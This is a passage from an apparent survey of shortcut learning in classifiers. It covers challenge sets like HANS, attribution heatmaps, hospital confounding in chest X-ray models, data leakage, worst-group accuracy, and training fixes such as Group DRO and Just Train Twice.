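Researchers can also insert a cue where it should make no difference. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) tested language-model agents that learn by reinforcement when to search the web and when to run code. The experimenters added an artificial tag to the factual training questions, where searching is useful, and later added the same tag to mathematics problems. The measure of unnecessary searches rose by 19.9 on one set of problems and 39.2 on another. When the experimenters instead put code-related tags on the mathematics training problems, adding those tags to factual questions hardly increased the use of code, so an odd string in a question was not enough by itself to cause more tool calls. The study shows that agents can learn such shortcuts, but because the experimenters planted the cue, it does not show how often ordinary training data contain them.

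A suggested answer is a more natural cue. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) gives the example of a prompt mentioning that a famous professor favours option C. Earlier studies had found that language models tend to follow such hints whether or not they are right, and then write a justification. The paper reproduced part of this behaviour in models trained on arithmetic with written steps. The models skipped steps more often when one number in the problem had a value correlated with the solution. Outside such experiments, an expert's opinion can be real evidence, so following it is a shortcut only where the hints are unreliable.

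The same kind of edit can also be a remedy. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that makes several versions of an input, each with a different value of the cue, and combines the model's predictions for them. Users must already know the cue and its possible values, and the theory assumes that the edits are accurate.

### Challenge sets

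Instead of editing existing examples, researchers can write new ones for which the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built such a challenge set for NLI and called it HANS. It tests three rules that a model might have learned:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
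- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken string of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- Constituent: a premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

The MultiNLI training data favors these rules. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the contradicting examples, only the premise contains a negation, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation and keep the overlap rule.

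For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates that support it and five that contradict it, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that made plausible sentences in any combination. They also used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training data in the constructions the templates needed.

All four models tested, including BERT, had high scores on MultiNLI. On HANS, they were almost always right when the rule gave the correct answer. When it gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was below 10 percent in most cases. A model that merely found the sentences confusing would be right about 50 percent of the time, so the low scores suggest that the models were following the rule.

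McCoy and colleagues also considered whether the examples were too difficult. Crowd workers scored 76 percent on a sample and linguists 97 percent. The crowd workers' accuracy was about the same for entailment (75 percent) and non-entailment (77 percent), so their errors did not follow the three rules. BERT also seemed to have the necessary grammar, since other research had found that it could match verbs to their subjects. Yet it scored 0 percent on HANS examples that swapped subject and object.

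When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, most models did very well on HANS. The models could have memorised the templates, so the researchers repeated the experiment with some types of example left out of the training data. BERT handled some of the missing types but scored 0 percent on passive sentences that entailed the hypothesis. Its training data still included many passive sentences that did not entail it, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means non-entailment.

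HANS scores have since improved for some networks. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, BERT scored 52.4 percent on the whole set after ordinary training, and RoBERTa scored 74.5 percent. A model that always followed the rules would score 50 percent, because the rules give the right answer in half of the examples. If RoBERTa got nearly all of that half right, it also got about half of the others right. Neither model's score estimates its accuracy in ordinary use, where exceptions to the rules are much rarer than in HANS.

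### Mapping what the classifier used

Researchers usually run the tests above because they already suspect a particular cue. Attribution methods can reveal cues that nobody suspected. They give each part of an input a score for its contribution to the classifier's output. For images, the scores form a heatmap.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron *j* divides its relevance *R*ⱼ among the neurons *i* that feed it, in proportion to their contributions *z*ᵢⱼ:

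*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ

The scores of all the pixels then add up to the output score.

One study compared a neural network with a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises small patches of an image. Both recognised horses well on the test set of PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector model's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Nobody had previously noticed that these tags appeared mainly on horse pictures.

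Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing images. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's "horse" decision but hardly affected the network's. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse".

Nobody can inspect thousands of heatmaps carefully, so they also developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and groups similar ones. For the horse pictures, it found four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other signs of riding, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network that people had missed when looking through the heatmaps. The network accepted only square images, so its developers had padded the others at the edges. The padding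 on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise aeroplanes.

These successes involved cues that always appeared in the same place in the image. A heatmap shows where the evidence is but not which property of it matters, such as an object's shape or its colour. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy had difficulty with complex features and with datasets in which very few examples contradicted the shortcut.

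Attribution also shows only what a classifier uses, not whether that use is harmful. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a network that had learned to play a computer version of pinball. It ignored the flippers and scored by repeatedly nudging the table. This worked very well in the game, but a real machine would have stopped play after a few hard nudges, and the heatmaps would look the same in either case.

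Counterfactual edits have the same limitation. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied their method to toxic online comments, all ten selected patterns met the test for learned shortcuts. Removing racial or ethnic terms lowered BERT's estimated probability of toxicity by 48.5 points, which is worrying because mentioning a group does not make a comment toxic. Removing words such as "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering the estimate by 66.8 points. But an insult is often what makes a comment toxic, so this pattern may be a core feature.

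### Naming shortcuts in sound recordings

Sound is harder to inspect than images, because a person has to listen to each highlighted passage. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) automate this listening in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*. They silence different 100-millisecond segments of a recording, measure how the classifier's output changes, and keep the most influential tenth of the segments. Six audio-language models then describe the remaining sound. Another language model condenses the descriptions of 30 recordings per class into a few concepts, and a concept counts only if at least three of the six models support it.

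To test the method, Bolaños and colleagues trained two classifiers for each of five target sounds. They trained one on recordings of the target without a certain background sound, and the other on recordings where the target always occurred with that sound. The table gives the classifiers' recall, averaged over target and non-target recordings.

| Target and background | Trained without background, tested without | Trained without, tested with | Trained with, tested without | Trained with, tested with |
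|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.899 | 0.801 | 0.868 | 0.943 |
| Dog, clock | 0.856 | 0.821 | 0.797 | 0.791 |
| Bird, wind | 0.762 | 0.845 | 0.713 | 0.889 |
| Car, male speech | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.767 | 0.897 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.579 | 0.847 |

For every target except dogs, the classifiers trained with the background did significantly worse without it, so Bolaños and colleagues concluded that four of the five had learned a shortcut. Their method identified laughter, and it identified both male and female speech as "speaking". For wind it produced only "continuous sound", which a person would have to interpret by listening. It raised no false alarm about clocks, but a single negative case can't establish how often false alarms occur.

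The evidence for the wind shortcut is also the least clear. The test used different recordings for the conditions with and without wind. Even the classifier trained without wind did better on the windy recordings by 0.083, nearly half the 0.176 difference for the classifier trained with wind, so the windy recordings may have been easier to classify.

The method also reported "beep" and "explosion" for a classifier trained on applause without laughter. Bolaños and colleagues think the audio-language models mistook dense applause for an explosion, and mistook the abrupt cuts that the alteration made in the music for a beep.

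### Multimodal models and unfamiliar inputs

Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, also rely on context. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to list things that often appear near an object, such as a road near a fire hydrant. An object detector then found the photographs in which each of these cues was most and least evident. *SpurLens* then asked each model whether the object was present and, for each object, kept the cue that changed the answers most. The table gives the average percentage of "yes" answers on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

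| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, without cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

Choosing the largest of many differences exaggerates the effect, because chance alone makes some differences large. Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline and concluded that chance could not explain them. The newest model, Qwen3.5 from February 2026, is a small version with 9 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest current models.

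When the cue was present, telling LLaVA to concentrate on key details and ignore misleading backgrounds raised the rate at which it reported absent objects from 12.5 to 24.6 percent. Naming the strongest cue in the prompt did not help much. Simple classifiers trained on the output of a vision encoder, the part of a model that processes the image, showed a similar dependence on context, so at least some of this dependence arises before the language part of the model.

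Like the audio experiment, this comparison uses one set of examples with the cue and a different set without it. A fire hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller or more poorly lit than one on a street. Ravuru and Srivastava object that such comparisons measure a correlation, not the effect of the cue.

Editing the photographs would avoid that problem, but the edits themselves can affect a model's answers. Hosseini and colleagues removed the parts of each image that contained the object and asked three of the models whether it was still there. Qwen2-VL answered yes for 35.3 percent of the edited COCO images with the cue and 15.1 percent of those without it, compared with 1.8 percent of ordinary photographs that contained neither the object nor the cue. The researchers attribute the increase from 1.8 to 15.1 percent to the unfamiliarity of the edited images, but the shape of the missing area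 may also have revealed the object. Either effect could make the 35.3 percent figure overstate the model's reliance on context.

A control edit can help show whether accuracy fell because the model relied on the removed cue or because the edited input was unfamiliar. If removing an irrelevant area of the same size lowers accuracy just as much, the drop is not evidence that the model relied on the cue. Researchers can also alter the training data in the same way and retrain the model. Whether they retrain matters when they hide fields in network packets. Retraining makes the altered inputs familiar, but the new model may use different features from the original.

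## Tests that change the population of test cases

Editing an input can make it unlike anything the classifier has seen. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the inputs intact and testing the classifier on different cases, such as patients from another hospital or birds on unusual backgrounds. However, two sets of cases usually differ in more than the suspected shortcut.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

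An external test set comes from a source that supplied none of the training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used one to study the hospital shortcut in chest X-rays. They collected 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2 percent at Mount Sinai, 1.2 percent at NIH and 1.0 percent in Indiana.

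Zech and colleagues trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and tested all three on new patients. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
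|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set but 0.733 and 0.805 within the two hospitals, about the same as the single-hospital networks. The combined AUC is higher because, at these pneumonia rates, nearly three quarters of the pairs it compares match a pneumonia case from Mount Sinai with a negative case from NIH. A model can rank those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861.

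The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana is therefore due more to the inflated internal score than to poor performance there. The network trained on both sources still scored highest of the three in Indiana, although the scores are imprecise because there were only 39 pneumonia cases.

Zech and colleagues trained another network to predict which hospital an X-ray came from. It was correct for 99.95 percent of NIH images and 99.98 percent of Mount Sinai images. The metal token in the corner was a strong clue, but covering it would not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty.

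Training at a single hospital does not remove such clues either. A network correctly classified every portable X-ray in a Mount Sinai test set as coming from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1 percent for inpatients and 32.8 percent for emergency patients.

These results show that a hospital shortcut was available. To test whether the pneumonia networks used it, Zech and colleagues drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. All had an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent, but the rates at the two hospitals varied from sample to sample. They trained a network on each sample and tested it on held-out patients from that sample and on the Indiana images.

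| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did at the original hospitals, but they did no better at Indiana. Their Indiana scores seem to fall as the imbalance grows, though the confidence intervals overlap, so the evidence for this fall is weaker than the evidence for the rise at the original hospitals.

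### COVID-19 images from separate collections

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained X-ray classifiers on positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. In an article by the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021), Joseph Janizek calls this worst-case confounding, because a model can succeed just by recognising which dataset an image came from.

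DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such classifiers in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their first dataset combined positive images from publications and websites with negative images from NIH. Their second took both kinds from the Valencia region of Spain, but from two separate collections. Classifiers trained on the first dataset lost half their predictive performance on the second. Those trained on the Spanish images also did well on held-out images from their own dataset and badly on the other, so collecting images in one region had not solved the problem.

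The two datasets also differed in their labels. Images in publications probably tend to show signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person's X-ray can look normal. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The drop in performance remained, and it also remained when they used simpler models.

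Researchers used heatmaps to trace the shortcut in a COVID-19 classifier. The heatmaps often highlighted the markers that show the left or right side of the body, arrows, and the edges of the image. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The classifier's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about one million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had so large an effect, so the classifier's unfamiliarity with edited images could not explain the result.

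DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative network to make negative images look positive and positive ones look negative. The network changed the markers and image borders, but it changed how opaque the lungs looked too, which is a real sign of the disease. The classifiers could have learned some of the pathology as well.

### What an external drop proves

A drop on an external test set shows that the original score does not apply to the new source. The cause may be a shortcut, a change in the core relation or a difference in labelling. Zech and colleagues had reason to suspect all three. Most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's labelling program also counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

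Their experiment with different pneumonia rates separates the shortcut from the other two causes. All five samples used the same hospitals and labelling methods, so a difference in patients or labels should have lowered the Indiana score even when the two training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates. With equal rates, the internal and external scores differed by only 0.007, compared with 0.258 in the most unequal sample.

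This check requires positive and negative cases from each source, which the COVID-19 datasets lacked. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek said that every institution in a study should supply both. Without such data, researchers can test for a labelling difference by relabelling the external cases under the original rule, and test for a shortcut by editing the suspected cue.

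A change in the core relation is harder to isolate. One can train a second model on only the core feature, such as the lungs without the rest of the image. If that model also does worse at the new hospital, and the labelling is the same, the signs of disease have probably changed. But cropping an X-ray to the lungs may not remove the shortcut, since the hospital could be identified from most regions of an image.

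Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of X-rays from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which continued until January 2022. To look for the cause, they retrained on the second set and redrew the first set's training data 200 times. A shortcut could explain such a drop, but so could changes in the disease or in the patients who had X-rays.

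A model whose score holds up at a new hospital may still rely on shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both of their datasets. If COVID-19 is more common in the same sex at both hospitals, a model that uses sex will keep part of its score. Zech and colleagues describe a similar problem with collapsed lungs. Treated patients often have a chest tube, so a model that detects the tube may score well at every hospital but miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

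Testing a dataset directly can reveal a known shortcut before anyone builds a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tests whether classifiers that respond to a single cue can separate positive from negative images. The tests revealed sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) identifies shortcut learning as a major reason a review early in the pandemic found no clinically viable models, and warns that more data does not necessarily help.

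### Worst-group accuracy

Researchers can also look for shortcuts within one dataset by computing worst-group accuracy, the measure that exposed the errors on blond men in CelebA:

worst-group accuracy = min over (*y*, *a*) of P(prediction = *y* | label = *y*, shortcut value = *a*)

In the earlier two-feature example, the classifier that always follows the shortcut has 95 percent average accuracy but 0 percent worst-group accuracy, because it is wrong whenever the shortcut disagrees with the label. A classifier that uses only the core feature is 80 percent accurate in all four groups, so it has lower average accuracy but higher worst-group accuracy.

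The standard benchmark for this measure is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one existing collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95 percent of waterbirds have an ocean or lake behind them, and 95 percent of landbirds have a forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

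Unlike the training set, the validation and test sets have half of the birds of each type on land and half on water. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists 1,199 validation images and 5,794 test images. With the training set's proportions, the validation set would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, and a single image would change that group's accuracy by 7 percentage points. To report an average comparable with ordinary testing, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set.

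An ordinarily trained network had an average accuracy of 97.3 percent on Waterbirds but 60.0 percent on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues also grouped the examples in MultiNLI, the language inference dataset, by label and by whether the hypothesis contained a negation. Average accuracy there was 82.5 percent, and worst-group accuracy was 65.7 percent. These gaps did not appear in training accuracy, which was at least 99.9 percent even for the worst group.

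Low accuracy in one group does not by itself prove that a classifier uses a shortcut. The group may contain harder cases, or the training set may include too few examples of it. The Waterbirds dataset largely rules out harder cases as the explanation because Sagawa and colleagues chose the backgrounds, so waterbirds on land should be about as easy to recognise as those on water. When researchers have not controlled the cue in this way, counterfactual edits can show whether it causes the errors.

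A classifier can be less accurate for some groups of patients without relying on a shortcut. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary classifier on intensive-care records from the MIMIC-IV database. Its accuracy was 80.0 percent on average and 72.1 percent for the worst group, with groups based on race and gender. On a registry of heart patients, with groups based on age and gender, the figures were much closer, at 95.1 and 93.3 percent. The gap on MIMIC-IV could, for example, be due to less complete records for patients in the worst group.

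### When the groups are unknown

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires labels for the shortcut as well as the class. If researchers have not identified the shortcut, they cannot form the right groups. The lowest accuracy among the known groups is then only an upper limit on the true worst-group accuracy, since the model may do worse on an unrecognised group. In medicine, one disease label can cover several subtypes, and a model may fail on a rare subtype that nobody recorded.

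One substitute is the lowest accuracy on any class, which Gourabathina and colleagues use to choose between models when they assume no group labels are available. This measure can detect a shortcut whose errors fall mainly in one class. It does not detect the shortcut in the two-feature example, because the classifier is 95 percent accurate on both classes.

Researchers can also try to find the groups by inspecting a model's errors, for example, or by clustering its heatmaps with SpRAy, though SpRAy works poorly when very few examples contradict the shortcut. With so few of these examples, even correct group labels leave too few cases to choose a model reliably. Delzer and Bender point out that many earlier evaluations avoided this problem by using validation sets with plenty of examples from the rare groups, as Waterbirds does.

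Improving a model's performance on known groups may not help unknown ones. Gourabathina and colleagues study models trained to do as well as possible on their worst known group. They prove that, for at least one choice of omitted group, either ordinary training is already optimal by that standard, or some optimal model does worse on the omitted group than the ordinarily trained model. The theorem does not imply that the optimal model does worse on every omitted group.

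### Keeping related samples on one side

Splitting images at random can reward a model for recognising patients, because images of the same patient often end up in both the training and test sets. Suppose a dataset has four images of each patient, and its developers randomly assign 80 percent of the images to training. For any test image, the chance that the patient's other three images are also outside the training set is about 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, so about 99 percent of test images show a patient who also appears in the training set.

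A grouped split prevents this by keeping all samples that share an identity on the same side. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study that predicted gene mutations from tissue images. The model was reported to work for new patients, but its test set contained other images of the training patients. Similarly, proteins in the same family resemble each other, so if the split places relatives on both sides, a model that predicts a protein's function can score well by recognising its family.

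Whether to split the data by patient, by hospital or by some other group depends on the claim being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan allow related samples on both sides of the split if old and new samples will be related in the same way in deployment. A model that will monitor the same patients for years may legitimately use what it has learned about each of them. If the model is for new patients, developers should split by patient. If it is for new hospitals, they should split by hospital, as an external test does. Zech and colleagues and DeGrave and colleagues both split their X-rays by patient, but their internal scores were too high because the same hospitals or collections supplied both the training and test images.

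If accuracy drops from a random split to a grouped one, the random split overstated performance on new patients. Recognition of individual patients is usually suspected, but the two test sets also contain different patients, and a small group of new patients may happen to be difficult. Repeating the grouped split with different patients shows how much of the drop could be due to chance. Another check is to give each patient a random label, shared by all of that patient's images, and then train and test with the random split. The images contain no signs of a random label, so accuracy clearly above chance means the model can recognise patients.

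Researchers do not always know which samples are related. X-rays of different patients may share a flaw because they came from the same scanner, and splitting the data by patient can still leave that flaw in both the training and test sets. Kapoor and Narayanan regard the general problem as hard because the structure of these dependencies is often unknown.

### Leakage across the sciences

Such mistakes seem to be common in research that uses machine learning. Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 affected papers in 22 reviews of errors, all of which had found leakage. They divide the faults into eight types. Some are elementary, such as having no separate test set, using the test data to select features, or leaving duplicates in both the training and test sets. In another, the input reveals the answer, as when a model predicts high blood pressure from the use of drugs that treat it. In the remaining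 types, the test set does not match the scientific claim because it contains related samples, an unrepresentative selection of cases, or data from before the training period.

The total of 294 affected papers does not give an error rate, because the reviews are not a systematic sample of science. It probably understates the number of affected papers in the fields covered, because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 affected papers. Eleven of the 41 reviews reported related samples in the training and test sets. One found this fault in all 17 satellite-imaging papers it examined, and another found it in four papers on computer networks.

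Leakage can change a scientific conclusion as well as a score. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where complex models seemed to do much better than logistic regression, a simple statistical method. All four papers that made this comparison contained leakage, and correcting it largely removed the complex models' advantage. One of the faults was using the training and test data together to fill in missing values. In Sharma's experiments, a simple version of that mistake changed scores by only about 0.1 points, but an error with a small average effect in one setting may still matter in another.

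*Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, a 2025 review of cancer biomarkers, still describes leakage as a recurring reason why machine learning results fail to replicate in independent groups of patients. It recommends Kapoor and Narayanan's model info sheets, in which researchers answer 21 questions to justify their claim that a result is free of leakage. The sheets depend on honest and correct answers, which other researchers can verify only if they can rerun the analysis.

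## Training methods meant to prevent shortcuts

Once a test has exposed a shortcut, developers can try to train a classifier that does not rely on it. Most methods change either the training examples or the loss function. All of them need some information about where the shortcut fails, though some need much more than others.

### Weighting the groups equally

The simplest method, group balancing, requires a group label for every training example. Developers either weight the examples so that every group counts equally or discard examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size.

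In the earlier two-feature example, the shortcut is right 95 percent of the time and the core feature 80 percent. Of 1,000 training examples, two groups of 475 fit the shortcut and two groups of 25 contradict it. If each example in the small groups gets 19 times the weight, all four groups count equally and the shortcut is right in exactly half of the weighted data. Its odds become 0.5/0.5 = 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The core feature is still right in 80 percent of each group, so the sum that determines the answer becomes

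log-odds = ± ln 4 ± ln 1 = ± 1.39 ± 0

The best classifier for the weighted data therefore follows the core feature. It is 80 percent accurate in every group, but on the original test set it is 15 points less accurate than a classifier that follows the shortcut. No method could avoid this loss while keeping every group at 80 percent, because any rule that did better in one group would do worse in another. If the core feature were perfectly accurate, there would be no loss.

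Balancing a dataset by discarding training examples also wastes data. It would leave only 100 of the 1,000 cases in the example above, and only 224 of the 4,795 images in the Waterbirds training set.

Balancing group sizes usually helps, but not always. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 40 percent of the examples from each of ten datasets, chosen either at random or to make the groups as equal in size as the data allowed. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy on seven datasets, including Waterbirds, where it rose from 58.2 to 83.3 percent. Balancing lowered worst-group accuracy on the other three, including CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, where it fell from 77.4 to 72.0 percent.

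### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) uses the same group labels but minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Sagawa and colleagues write the objective as

min over θ of max over *g* of (1/*n*_g) Σ ℓ(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ; θ)

θ is the network's weights, *n*_g is the number of training examples in group *g*, and the sum runs over those examples. In practice, every update uses all the groups, and a group counts for more if its recent losses have been high. In the two-feature example, Group DRO produces the same rule as balancing. The two methods give different results when one group is harder than the others, because balancing minimises the average group loss, while Group DRO keeps shifting weight to the hardest group.

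Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises the training set, because every group's training loss is then close to zero and there is almost nothing left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with strong regularisation, meaning restrictions that stop a network from fitting its training data perfectly. For the image networks, they penalised the squared size of the weights, raising the penalty's coefficient from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for the CelebA hair-colour task. The stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI, the language inference dataset, but stopping training early did. The table gives their 2019 test accuracies in percent.

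| Dataset and regularisation | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
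| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Regularisation alone lowered accuracy on the worst group in both image datasets. When a network can't fit every training example, ordinary training leaves the errors on rare ones because they add little to the average loss. With the strong penalty, ordinary training reached only 35.7 percent training accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 97.5 percent for Group DRO.

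Even with the penalty, test accuracy in the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points below training accuracy, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add *C*/√*n*_g to each group's loss, where *n*_g is the number of training examples in the group and *C* is a constant that developers tune. The amount added for a group of 100 examples is ten times the amount for a group of 10,000, so training gives more weight to small groups.

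The regularised Group DRO models in the table had average accuracy 0.7 to 1.3 points lower than models trained in the standard way. The drop was probably smaller than in the two-feature example because, in these datasets, the shortcut adds less accuracy beyond what the core features provide. It still depended on the settings, and was 4.1 points on Waterbirds when early stopping replaced the penalty.

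### Using a first model's mistakes

Labelling the shortcut in every training example is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, replaced these labels with the mistakes of a first model. Their method, JTT, has two stages:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way for a limited number of steps *T*, and collect the training examples it gets wrong in an error set *E*.
2. Train a final classifier on data in which each example in *E* appears λ times and every other example once.

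If the first classifier follows the shortcut in the two-feature example, *E* contains exactly the 5 percent of cases where the shortcut is wrong. After copying, the shortcut's log-odds are ln(95/(5λ)), or ln(19/λ). They are zero when λ is 19, as they are with group balancing, but the final classifier follows the core feature as long as they are between −ln 4 and ln 4, which is true for any λ between 4.75 and 76.

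The method can backfire if the first classifier has learned the core feature instead. *E* then contains the 20 percent of cases where the core feature indicates the wrong class, and including each of them 19 times changes that feature's log-odds from 1.39 to ln(4/19), or −1.56. The final classifier would learn to treat the core feature as evidence against the class it usually indicates. The first classifier may also memorise the exceptions if it is trained for too long, which would leave *E* empty.

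JTT therefore depends on choosing *T* and λ well. Liu and colleagues chose them by worst-group accuracy on a small validation set with group labels. Across two image and two text datasets, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ordinary training, closing 75 percent of the gap to Group DRO. It lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points.

Gourabathina and colleagues reran JTT without group labels, choosing the settings that gave the highest accuracy on the worst-performing class. The table compares their worst-group accuracies with those published earlier.

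| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT without group labels | JTT tuned with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 71.2 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 48.3 | 81.1 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 51.0 | 69.3 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 65.1 | 72.6 |

Without group labels, JTT did worse than ordinary training on three of the four datasets. Differences in implementation may explain some of the gap between the last two columns. On a registry of heart patients, where Gourabathina and colleagues ran both versions themselves, JTT scored 67.2 percent without group labels and 90.2 percent with them, both below the 93.3 percent for ordinary training.

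Dharmasiri and colleagues tested the assumption that a model's mistakes identify the examples that contradict a shortcut. They scored each training example by how far a trained model's output was from the correct label, then trained new classifiers on only the highest-scoring or only the lowest-scoring examples. The highest-scoring, or hardest, examples tended to contradict the shortcut. On Waterbirds, a classifier trained on the hardest 40 percent had a worst-group accuracy of 74.6 percent, compared with 58.2 percent for a random subset and 30.2 percent for the easiest examples. But on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 38.3 percent after training on the hardest examples and 79.0 percent after training on the easiest.

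Training on a less biased subset did not guarantee a better classifier. When Dharmasiri and colleagues kept the size of each group fixed, choosing the hardest examples within each group gave lower worst-group accuracy than choosing examples at random. Examples with high difficulty scores may be mislabelled or very unusual. These results do not apply directly to JTT, which also keeps the easy examples, but copying its error set would duplicate any mislabelled examples in it.

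### Retraining the last layer

Networks that follow a shortcut often still encode the core feature, as Tsoy and Konstantinov found when they retrained only the final layer on clean images. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which uses that encoded feature. Developers train a network normally, freeze everything except its last layer, and retrain that layer on a small set with the same number of examples from each group. DFR is fast and needs group labels only for the small set.

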